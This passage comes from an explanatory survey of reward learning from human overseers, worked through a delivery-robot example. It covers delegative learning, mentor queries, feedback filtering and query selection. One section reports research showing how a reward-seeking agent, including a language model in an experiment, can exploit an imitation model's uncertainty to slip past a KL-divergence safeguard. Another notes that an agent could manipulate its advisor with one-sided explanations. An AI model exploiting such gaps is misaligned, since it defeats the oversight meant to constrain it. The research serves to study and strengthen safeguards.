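These figures show only how the limits scale, because they omit constants that can be large. The limit on regret includes a factor that grows with the number of hypotheses, the number of actions, 1/ε and the loss from ordinary mistakes. With three hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1 and ordinary mistakes that lose no points, this factor is about 10. The limit at γ = 0.9999 then rises to about 10,100 points, which is more than the agent could lose, and this figure omits another constant whose value the theorem does not give. The corresponding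 factor for delegations is about 38, so 10 delegations become about 380. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent eventually learns, but it gives only weak limits over a moderate horizon.

### What a sane advisor contributes

A sane advisor can know almost nothing about the task. A bandit, for example, has a single state, and no action has lasting consequences. It therefore contains no traps, so an advisor who picks one of three actions at random counts as sane for any ε below one third. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would do badly, but one that observes its own rewards can find the best action.

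Where there are traps, the advisor needs to do more than avoid them. Suppose the delivery robot works for years, but its owner will scrap it if it breaks a vase. An advisor who always stays put never enters this trap but fails the second condition. The robot would never see the advisor take the long route, so it would have no evidence that the long route is safe. An advisor who delivers on 40% of trips and stays put on the rest is sane. The robot learns from the advisor that the long route is safe and from its own rewards that delivering beats staying put, so it can deliver every time.

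This division of labour disappears if the robot cannot observe its reward. In Kosoy's earlier setting, only the advisor sees the reward, and the agent has to infer the best action from how often the advisor takes each one. There, the robot would conclude that staying put is better, because the advisor does it more often. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that the earlier guarantee required the advisor to choose the optimal action with the highest probability. The advisor also had to become more careful as the horizon grew, so that the chance of entering a trap shrank towards zero. The advisor can therefore be much less skilled when the agent observes the reward.

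Even this weaker requirement may be too strong for people. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* acknowledges that the requirement is unrealistic because it assumes the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe. In online discussion, critics raised the related objection that a person who acts sensibly alone may not do so after taking over a plan that an AI system has half completed. If the system is building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who does not understand reactors cannot tell which next step is catastrophic.

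Kosoy replied that the advisor could keep a diary and carry out a complicated plan only after writing down the reasons for it. The agent would learn to do the same, because it restricts itself to what the advisor might do. Before building the reactor, it would have to write an explanation that the advisor could have written. She accepted that this would not fully prevent manipulation, since the agent could record every argument for a plan and none against it. She had not proved anything about the diary, and it helps only if the advisor can judge the explanation. She also agreed that the theory in its current form is more or less a way to get the protection of human review with fewer reviews.

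### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's proof assumes a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one of them. A robot in a real building never sees the same scene twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore allow infinitely many states and let the agent apply what it has learned in one state to similar ones. Their agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and is never reset. At any step, it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do.

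The central assumption is local generalization. Suppose the mentor once showed the agent an action in state s′, and the agent considers using it in a new state s. Then

difference in safety between the mentor's action for s and the mentor's action for s′, both taken in s ≤ L × distance between s and s′

L is a fixed number that the agent does not need to know. If L is 0.02 per centimetre and the robot is 5 centimetres from a position where the mentor has advised it, following the old advice adds at most 10 percentage points to the risk of breaking the vase. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the agent measures similarity. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure has to treat the two as different.

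The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and looks for the nearest state in which the mentor has recommended that action. If that state is close enough, the agent takes the predicted action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor shows. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

Plaut and colleagues proved that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both shrink towards zero. The proof also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. If n numbers describe a state and T is the number of steps, the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, over a million steps this gives about 32,000 questions for n = 1, but about 534,000 for n = 10,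 which is more than half of all steps.

Regret here means the shortfall compared with the mentor, not with the best policy. The mentor can make mistakes and even enter traps, and the agent has no guarantee of doing better. The agent doesn't use observed rewards and learns about the task only from what the mentor does. If the mentor always stands still next to the vase, the robot satisfies the guarantee by standing still too. Kosoy's agent has a separate source of task information, so it can outperform its advisor.

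The proof also clarifies when avoiding harm is enough to learn a task. Plaut and colleagues first show that their agent avoids catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor, and then derive that it earns almost as much reward. The second result follows because the first covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including some under which failing to land is itself a catastrophe. An agent that has to be safe under all of these definitions must stay close to what the mentor does, including the mentor's work on the task. Forbidding only one kind of harm does not ensure that the agent learns the task, which is why the lander could avoid every intervention by staying in the air.

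Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation and an exact measure of how unfamiliar each state is, and obtaining that measure remains a major open problem. They suggest that earlier data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

### Staying close to an imitation of people

An agent could use such data to build a model that imitates people, and then seek reward without straying far from that model. Staying close to it serves as a broad prohibition against anything people would not do. Developers of language models use this method when they penalise divergence between the model in training and a base model that predicts human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that the method can fail as a safeguard because the agent stays close to a prediction of human behaviour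 rather than to human behaviour itself.

Suppose the robot enters a new building, and its imitation model assigns 99% probability to people there always taking the long route and 1% to their always taking the short one. In fact, nobody would ever take the short route. If the robot takes it on the first trip, this adds ln 100 = 4.6 nats of divergence from the model (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The model then assigns 100% probability to people there taking the short route, so later trips along it add no divergence. A robot limited to 10 nats over its whole working life can therefore break a vase on every trip, even though its divergence from the people themselves, who would never take that route, is infinite.

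Cohen and colleagues generalise this argument in four steps:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator is uncertain and has to give some probability to actions that people would never take.
2. An agent that seeks reward can exploit this probability.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, such as "do whatever maximises the score".
4. An imitator that favours simple explanations is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

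They proved a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of people and gives shorter programs more weight. For each model, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to maximising reward. Both models fit the human data equally well, and the second program is only slightly longer if the event is simple to describe. The imitator therefore gives the second model non-negligible weight, and the agent can behave as that model predicts while diverging only slightly from the imitator. More human data increase this divergence only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

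The researchers also tested whether a language model behaves similarly. The agent played a teacher and earned up to 1 point for each positive reply from a student. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and also served as the base model for the teacher. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5 points, and silent turns were short enough that many fit in the conversation. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent also moved towards silence but could not sustain it as consistently.

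A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher answers a student with repeated silence in even that small a share of real conversations. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the base model a better teacher than the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour within a small budget. It does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem concerns an imitator that no real computer could run.

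Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps all the models of people that remain reasonably probable and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. They describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

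In the new building, the two models disagree completely, so both routes get a probability of 0 and the robot asks for help. The person takes the long route, which rules out the model that predicted the short one, and the robot can continue alone. If the imitator keeps an accurate model of the person among its models, it assigns a probability of 0 to any action the person would never take, and no finite budget lets the agent take that action. The probability of asking for help also falls towards zero over time.

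Pessimism lowers performance, since an agent limited to what people might do cannot use strategies that no person would consider. The researchers did not test the pessimistic imitator because there was no practical way to compute it. They suggest approximating it with a collection of separately trained models. But if all of those models wrongly gave the short route a small probability, the minimum across them would also be above zero, and the robot could again accept the penalty for breaking the vase.

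## How a learner can notice feedback it cannot explain

The methods so far help an agent decide which of its hypotheses about the overseer's wishes is most probable. If the overseer cares about something that no hypothesis contains, all of them are wrong, but Bayes' rule still divides the probability among them. Researchers call this hypothesis-space misspecification. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot that carries a cup while a person pushes its arm down to keep the cup close to the table. If the robot has no measure of height above the table, it treats the push as evidence about something it does measure, such as distance from a laptop.

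A robot that tracks its uncertainty also cannot detect whether any of its hypotheses fits the feedback well if it only compares them with one another. The comparison only identifies which hypothesis fits best.

### A detour past the window

Suppose the overseer steers the delivery robot to the table along a 12-step detour past a window, so that people outside can see the robot. Its three hypotheses cover only the delivery, the vase and the number of steps. The vase stays intact, so the detour scores 10 − 12 = −2 if delivery matters and −12 if it doesn't.

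The robot assumes that the overseer was choosing among four behaviours and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Its hypotheses start with equal probability.

| Hypothesis | Short route | Long route | Stay put | Detour | Chance that the overseer picks the detour | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: delivery and vase both matter | −14 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1.6% | 97.9% |
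| H2: delivery is worth nothing | −24 | −8 | 0 | −12 | 0.0006% | 0.04% |
| H3: the vase is worth nothing | 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

All three hypotheses make the detour very unlikely, but H1 makes it the least unlikely, so the robot assigns H1 a probability of about 98%. It then takes the long route and misses the window. H1 is right about the delivery and the vase, but the robot does not detect that anything is missing.

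Even under the best hypothesis, the overseer would choose the detour with a probability of only 1.6%. This low probability is a warning sign, but the robot loses it when it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

### Situational confidence

Bobu and colleagues keep this information by having the robot estimate β, the overseer's consistency in the Boltzmann model, instead of fixing it in advance. They use it as a measure of situational confidence, which is how well the robot's hypotheses explain the overseer's input in the current situation. The method has four steps:

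1. The robot starts with a joint belief b(θ, β), which gives a probability to every pair of a hypothesis θ and a value of β.
2. When the overseer gives some input, the robot uses the Boltzmann model to calculate how probable that input was under each pair.
3. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule: b′(θ, β) = P(input | θ, β) × b(θ, β) ÷ sum of the same product over all pairs.
4. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot treats the input as unexplained.

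Suppose β can be either 0 or 1, with equal prior probability. At β = 0 the overseer picks among the four behaviours at random, so the detour has a probability of 0.25 under each hypothesis, for a sum of 0.75. At β = 1 the sum is 0.016. The robot therefore gives β = 0 a probability of 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.016), or about 98%, which means it cannot explain the demonstration.

A low β also reduces learning, because at β = 0 the input carries no information about the hypotheses. The probability of H1 rises only from 33.3% to 34.7%, the long route still has an expected return of −1.3, and the robot stays put. This caution also makes the robot largely ignore the useful evidence that the overseer delivered the cup and avoided the vase.

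Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses to low confidence. A robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification. One carrying out its own task could set the input aside and continue. A robot could also plan with its averaged belief, which automatically gives little influence to input the robot cannot explain. In their experiments, the robot arm gave way when someone pushed it, whether or not it learned from the push.

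Bobu and colleagues describe each hypothesis as a list of weights on features, which are measurable aspects of the behaviour such as distance from an object. Doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same probabilities, so β has no fixed meaning unless the scale of the weights is fixed. They therefore treat each list of weights as a vector and scale it to length 1.

### Tests on a robot arm

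In their first case study, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint robot arm by hand. The arm had to carry a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot considered three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It compared 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

| What participants tried to do | Did the robot have this feature? | What the robot inferred |
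|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every hypothesis |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Confidence that the laptop mattered in some demonstrations, low confidence in others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

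The table-height result shows that low confidence can also arise when the robot defines a feature differently from how people understand it. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best demonstration would have moved the cup straight down to table height and kept it there. Most participants lowered the cup gradually because that seemed more natural to them, but the robot treated this as noise.

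In the second case study, another 12 people each corrected the arm with a push while it was moving. Calculating the joint belief was too slow for this, so the researchers estimated β from the efficiency of the push:

β = k ÷ (2λ × (squared size of the push − squared size of the smallest push with the same effect))

Here k is the number of joint torques in a push, λ is the weight of the person's effort, and "the same effect" means the same change in the features the robot knows. If someone wants the cup lower and pushes straight down, the push is efficient and β is high. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, a much smaller push would have lowered it as much, so β is low. With k = 7 and λ = 1, a push with a squared size of 10 gives β = 3.5 if the smallest push with the same effect has a squared size of 9, but β = 0.39 if it has a squared size of 1. In the case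 study, β was significantly higher when participants corrected a feature the robot knew (p = 0.0017).

The researchers used these pushes to work out how likely a correction is to be explained, given its β. The robot then changes its weights in proportion:

new weights = old weights − α × P(explained) × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The formula has a minus sign because the weights are penalties. α sets the size of the step. With α = 0.1, a push that brings the cup 5 units closer to the table raises the weight on distance from the table by 0.45 if P(explained) is 0.9, but by only 0.01 if it is 0.02. A robot with a fixed β always makes the full change of 0.5.

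Another 12 people then compared the two learning methods. The robot either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and participants had to correct it. The robot had the relevant feature in only half of the tasks. Participants tried both methods on every task without knowing how they worked.

When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001) and made its weights shift less during learning (p = 0.0025). When it had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). But they did not rate the robot as understanding them better or completing the task better, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a correction still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

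The researchers told participants what to correct and showed them the desired path. They had also calibrated the method on the same arm, using pushes whose purpose they knew. The study therefore does not show how well the method would work for someone who corrects a robot for their own reasons.

### Wrong explanations that fit

Some participants who started from a different position moved the cup away from their body along a path that also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly concluded with confidence that they cared about the laptop. The delivery robot would make a similar mistake if the window were on the long route and the overseer demonstrated that route only because of the window. H1 would explain this choice well, so the robot would raise the probability of β = 1 from 50% to 54%, and to 80% after a second demonstration. It would become more confident without learning the overseer's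 reason. If someone later closed the curtains, the robot would still take the long route, even if the overseer now preferred another.

Bobu and colleagues regard this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach, and it gets worse as the hypothesis space grows. A robot with three hypotheses cannot explain the detour, but one with thousands will probably have a hypothesis that fits, such as that the overseer likes to pass doors, if there are several along the detour. It then attributes any remaining mismatch to slight noise in the overseer's behaviour, when in fact the right hypothesis is missing. Large neural networks can represent a great many reward functions, so a good fit to a single piece of feedback is weak evidence that the network has interpreted it correctly.

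One response is to collect more varied input. If the overseer demonstrates the task in a second building, where the path past the window has no doors, the door hypothesis fails. A wrong hypothesis may fit one demonstration, but it is less likely to fit all of them if they vary. More demonstrations of the same detour would not help, because the doors and the window would always appear together. Collecting varied input also takes more of the overseer's time, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how to ask for sufficiently diverse input.

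### Asking about the missing feature

A robot that detects that it is missing a feature can ask the overseer to teach it that feature. In the method from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for feature traces if a correction produces a β below the threshold. In each trace, the person moves the robot from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable.

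A trace provides many comparisons because every earlier state should score higher than every later one. In the experiments, an average trace had 39 states, which gives 39 × 38 ÷ 2 = 741 comparisons. The robot trains a neural network on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, adds the trained network to its list of features, and then uses the original correction to work out how much the new feature matters.

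The overseer could give the delivery robot traces that start at the window and lead away from it. Suppose the robot then adds a hypothesis, H4, under which passing the window is worth 6 points and everything else matches H1. Under H4 the detour scores 4 points, and at β = 1 an overseer with these wishes would choose it 87% of the time. If the robot resets to equal probabilities and reconsiders the demonstration, the probability of β = 1 is 47% instead of 2%. A second demonstration of the detour raises it to 75%, and almost all of that probability is on H4.

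Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks on a physical arm, each with one missing feature, feature traces from an expert led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data tested. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces per feature. The rewards built from their features were still more accurate than those the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm. However, an expert supplied the corrections that taught the robot how to combine the features.

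All the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. In a home, a person would have to work out which feature the robot was missing and then express it as a movement. Bobu and colleagues point out that this may be impossible for an abstract feature such as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that a person can teach each feature before demonstrating the task. This avoids waiting for a failed correction but requires the person to know the features in advance.

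Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the overseer has not paid attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β, which measures how carefully the person handled that feature. The Boltzmann formula contains only the product of this β and the feature's weight. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at a different distance each time, the product is close to zero. No number of such demonstrations can show whether the laptop doesn't matter to them or they were concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

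One robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It uses a language model to judge which features are likely to matter for the task. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, these requests led to significantly more accurate rewards than random requests or passive data collection.

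Giving another demonstration can be hard for someone who struggled with the first one. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead had the robot ask people to compare two paths and tell them which feature to focus on. In simulation, aiming the comparisons at the neglected features beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both the aiming and the explanations improved the learned reward. But both methods start from a list of candidate features, so a robot without a window feature would not ask about the window.

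### Unreliable overseers and misunderstood ones

An overseer's input can also be hard to explain because it is wrong. Several methods estimate how reliable a teacher is and filter the feedback accordingly. REPaIR, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, estimates trust separately for each state and action, because a teacher may understand some parts of a task better than others. It checks the feedback against a reward that the robot observes. For praise,

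trust = (best return seen with this action and feedback − lowest such return) ÷ (highest such return − lowest such return)

For criticism, the trust is 1 minus this fraction. The robot keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and discards the rest. In one of their set-ups, the limits were 0.35 and 0.05. If the delivery robot observes the true returns of −14, 2 and 0, it treats the overseer's labels as follows:

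| Label | Trust | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" for the short route | 0 | Reversed |
| "Bad" for the short route | 1 | Kept |
| "Bad" for the long route | 1 − 16/16 = 0 | Reversed |
| "Bad" for staying put | 1 − 14/16 = 0.125 | Discarded |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR in a simulated sorting task, varying the share of states that received correct feedback from 0% to 100%. They added it to three learning algorithms and compared each with the same algorithm at ten fixed levels of trust. With policy shaping, REPaIR matched or beat most of the fixed levels at every quality of feedback. With two versions of TAMER, it did so except when the feedback was perfect and filtering could not help. REPaIR also did better in a test on a real robot, but with five runs per method the difference was not significant (p = 0.44).

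REPaIR depends on a correct reward. Suppose the robot instead observes the reward that leaves out the vase, with returns of 6, 2 and 0. The label "bad" for the short route now has a trust of 1 − 6/6 = 0, so the robot reverses it and treats the overseer's correct warning as advice to take the route that breaks the vase.

*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) does not need a reward. It trains a classifier on a small set of correct labels and uses it to predict the teacher's later labels. It keeps the later labels closest to the classifier's predictions, flips those furthest from them, and continues to train both the agent and the classifier on the resulting labels.

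In three simulated tasks, this method beat the unfiltered algorithm when labels were limited and 30% or 40% of them were wrong. It learned to land a simulated spacecraft with 30% wrong labels, but with 40% its average score was below the success threshold. The teacher was a program whose labels the researchers flipped at random, and the algorithm was given the error rate. With unlimited labels in a pole-balancing task, even the unfiltered algorithm eventually learned with 40% of them wrong, because random errors average out.

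When a robot misunderstands its overseer, the overseer's apparent errors follow a pattern. Suppose the classifier has learned from labels about deliveries and the vase, and the overseer then labels the long route "bad" each time because it misses the window. These labels differ most from what the classifier expects, so the filter flips them to "good" and removes the only evidence about the window. Discounting, flipping or averaging the feedback can help if the overseer is unreliable, but if the overseer is right and the robot lacks a hypothesis that explains the feedback, the robot needs to keep the feedback and extend its set of hypotheses.

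Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that low situational confidence (β) can mean either that a hypothesis is missing or that the Boltzmann model describes the person badly, and β alone cannot distinguish the two. The consistency of the person's advice offers a further clue. Scherf, Turan and Koert measure it in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* as the share of recent advice in a state that recommends the same action. An action recommended 8 times out of 10 scores (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and one recommended half of the time or less scores 0. Their algorithm also scores how well the advice has worked and whether the person shows signs of hesitation, such as slow responses, then uses the lowest of the three scores as its trust in the advice.

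In the researchers' simulated grid world, consistency and past results helped when the wrong advice varied. When the wrong advice was always the same, these two cues gave no clear advantage over a method that gradually trusted the agent more in every state. Adding signs of hesitation solved this problem, but the researchers had simulated those signs to be right 95% of the time. A misunderstood overseer would be consistent and would have no reason to hesitate.

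The delivery robot could therefore combine consistency with situational confidence. If the overseer demonstrates the detour ten times, the robot with two values of β becomes increasingly certain that β = 0, which describes someone who chooses at random. But a person choosing at random among four behaviours would pick the same one ten times in a row only about once in 262,000 attempts. Low confidence together with high consistency suggests that the overseer has a reason the robot cannot represent. That reason may still be mistaken, since an overseer who wrongly believes that the long route is blocked would also take the detour every time, so the robot would have to ask why.

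## How the choice of question determines what is learned

The designer of a query chooses which behaviours the overseer sees, what form the answer takes, when in training to ask, and which overseer to ask. Each choice limits what the agent can learn, even when the overseer is honest and careful.

For the delivery robot, suppose the prohibition on breaking the vase has ruled out H3 (the vase is worth nothing). H1 (delivery and vase both matter) and H2 (delivery is worth nothing) remain, with a probability of one half each. The long route has an expected return of (2 − 8) ÷ 2 = −3, so the robot stays put. It can now ask a perfectly consistent overseer to choose between any two of its behaviours:

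| Question | Answer under H1 | Answer under H2 | Information | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route or stay? | Stay | Stay | 0 bits | 0 points |
| Short route or long route? | Long | Long | 0 bits | 0 points |
| Long route or stay? | Long | Stay | 1 bit | 1 point |

The last column gives the value of information, which is how much the answer raises the robot's best expected return. For "long route or stay?" it is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 − 0 = 1 point. Questions about the short route are worth 0 points because the robot already knows the answers from the prohibition. Before the prohibition, "short route or stay?" was worth 2 points and "long route or stay?" 1.33, so the robot's best question has changed. If it keeps asking about the short route, the overseer will answer correctly every time, but the robot will never find out whether anyone wants the cup.

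### Questions that people can answer

A robot with many possible behaviours needs an automatic way to pick its questions. An acquisition function scores every possible question, and the robot asks the one with the highest score. The value of information would be the natural score, but computing it requires working out the robot's best policy after every possible answer to every possible question, so researchers use scores that are easier to compute.

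Volume removal was a popular choice in robotics until Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in it. The score is

volume removal = 1 − sum over the possible answers of (predicted probability of the answer)²

The robot predicts the probability of each answer by averaging over its hypotheses. With two options, the score is highest when each answer has a predicted probability of one half, which gives 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Such a question is meant to eliminate about half of the hypotheses, whichever answer the robot receives. But the robot may also predict one half because the two options are equally good, in which case the answer eliminates nothing.

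Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query with identical options always gets the maximum score under volume removal. If the delivery robot's overseer follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, "long route or stay?" scores 0.493, while "long route or the same long route?" scores 0.5. An algorithm that found the true maximum would offer the overseer two copies of the same trip. Volume removal had worked in practice because the search usually settled on another question before reaching a meaningless one.

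Even when the options differ, they can be too similar for a person to tell apart. In an example from the same paper, a household robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and starts with all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. To split this range in half, volume removal has the robot ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

Expected information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the overseer's own uncertainty:

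information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true hypothesis were known

Both terms are entropies, in bits. If the question compares two copies of the same trip, the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, but so is the overseer's, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For "long route or stay?" at β = 1, the gain is 0.99 − 0.27 = 0.72 bits. The score is therefore high for questions whose answer the robot cannot predict but the overseer can give with confidence.

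Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop. Each query has a penalty, in the same units as information gain, and the robot stops once every remaining query's penalty exceeds its expected information gain. Looking further ahead cannot change this decision, because later answers partly repeat earlier ones, so no later question can be expected to reveal more than the best one available now. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the delivery robot would stop after hearing "long", since repeating the question would yield only 0.001 bits. After hearing "stay", it would ask again and expect to gain 0.39 bits, because an overseer who wants the cup delivered says "stay" by mistake 12% of the time.

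In a user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 people answered questions about a real robot with an arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, half chosen by each method, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulations they also preferred the final behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The information-gain method still depends on a model of when people find a choice difficult, and its estimate of which questions are easy will be wrong if that model is wrong.

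### Questions that change what the agent does

Information gain still does not measure whether an answer matters for the task. Suppose the delivery robot also doesn't know whether the penalty for breaking a vase is 20 points or 40. A question that determines the penalty yields 1 bit, as much as "long route or stay?" does with a perfectly consistent overseer. But the short route is worse than staying put with either penalty, so the answer cannot change what the robot does, and the question has a value of 0.

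Christiano and colleagues found a related problem in 2017. They trained several reward models and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this made the agent perform worse. They called the method a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by the value of information instead.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm called IDRL. Its opening example is a robot that collects food for a person and has time for only four moves. The robot can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and corn. Two policies could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. An algorithm that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four.

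IDRL repeats the following steps:

1. Draw several reward functions at random from the current beliefs and find a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query with the highest information gain about that difference.
4. Update the beliefs with the answer.

For the delivery robot, the candidates are taking the long route, which is best under H1, and staying put, which is best under H2. The long route earns 2 points more than staying put under H1 and 8 points fewer under H2. The answer to "Long route or stay?" shows which of these differences is correct. The price of the vase doesn't affect the difference, so IDRL gives the question about the price a score of 0.

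Lindner and colleagues considered choosing questions to identify the best policy instead. This would require a probability for every possible policy, and the robot would waste questions distinguishing between policies that are almost equally good. Choosing questions to estimate the difference in return between policies avoids that waste, because a small difference leaves little to be uncertain about.

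In the main test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated short clips of its behaviour. The table shows the regret (the shortfall from the best policy) after 20 queries.

| How the algorithm chose its queries | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| By information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
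| IDRL, with candidate policies chosen only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the whole reward did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the queries along the entire corridor. IDRL first queried clips near the starting point, then clips farther along as the robot learned to go further. The reward function it learned was accurate where it mattered, but not necessarily more accurate overall.

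IDRL needed about 40 hours of computation, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Its advantage was smaller in other experiments. In a driving simulation, it barely beat ordinary information gain. In a set of standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions in a few tasks, including Half Cheetah.

A reward function that is accurate only where it matters for one building may fail in the next, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge. If the delivery robot moves to a building where the only route passes a vase, the price of that vase may decide whether it should deliver at all. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, therefore let the designer specify what the learned reward has to get right, and where. The designer supplies a function f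 that measures how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand. Then

score of a query = sum over the answers of P(answer) × average f between two reward functions drawn from the beliefs after that answer

For example, let f be 1 if two reward functions recommend the same behaviour and 0 if they don't. The delivery robot has four possible reward functions, since H1 or H2 may be true and the vase penalty may be 20 or 40 points. Two drawn at random recommend the same behaviour half of the time, so the average of f is 0.5. Learning the size of the penalty leaves this average unchanged, but learning the answer to "long route or stay?" raises it to 1, after which further questions cannot improve the score. If the designer instead defined f by the behaviours available in the next building, the question about the penalty could score higher. Ordinary information gain is the special case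 in which f rewards certainty about the exact parameters.

Ellis and colleagues tested several versions of f in three settings where the questions came from one domain and the robot would use the reward in another:

- Artificial trajectories with 15 features, of which 10 were distributed differently in the second domain.
- A simulated robot arm that feeds a patient. The questions showed one make of arm, and the reward was for another.
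- Comments from two internet forums. The questions were about veterinary advice, and the reward had to predict judgments of writing about philosophy.

Their method beat information gain in all three settings, by up to 85%. A program answered the questions, and its answers agreed with its true reward function about 95% of the time. In the forum test, the version of f designed to predict people's answers also did better at ranking comments than the version designed for ranking. A designer therefore cannot assume that the measure that describes the goal is also the best one for choosing questions.

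In a 2026 user study, Merker, Walker and Bobu aimed comparisons at neglected features. The results are evidence that targeted questions also help when people answer them.

### Asking designers to compare reward functions

Designers usually write a reward function, watch what the agent does, and revise the function until the behaviour looks right. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) turned this process into a series of questions. In their example, Alice programs an assistant to buy flights. She would pay 5 dollars extra to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She penalises the price, sees the assistant choose a cheap flight with a stopover, adds a penalty for stopovers and is satisfied. But the assistant has not yet chosen an overnight flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise them, and it buys one the next time.

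An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's final reward function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she was likely to choose a function that produces good behaviour in the situations she tested:

P(designer chooses function w) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that w produces in the training environment)

This prevents the assistant from taking her function literally, but the assistant still learns only which behaviour she considers best. Mindermann and colleagues have her choose from a small set of reward functions, none of which has to produce the best behaviour. One might lead to an 8-dollar daytime flight and another to a 6-dollar overnight flight. If she picks the first, the assistant learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than 2 dollars to her.

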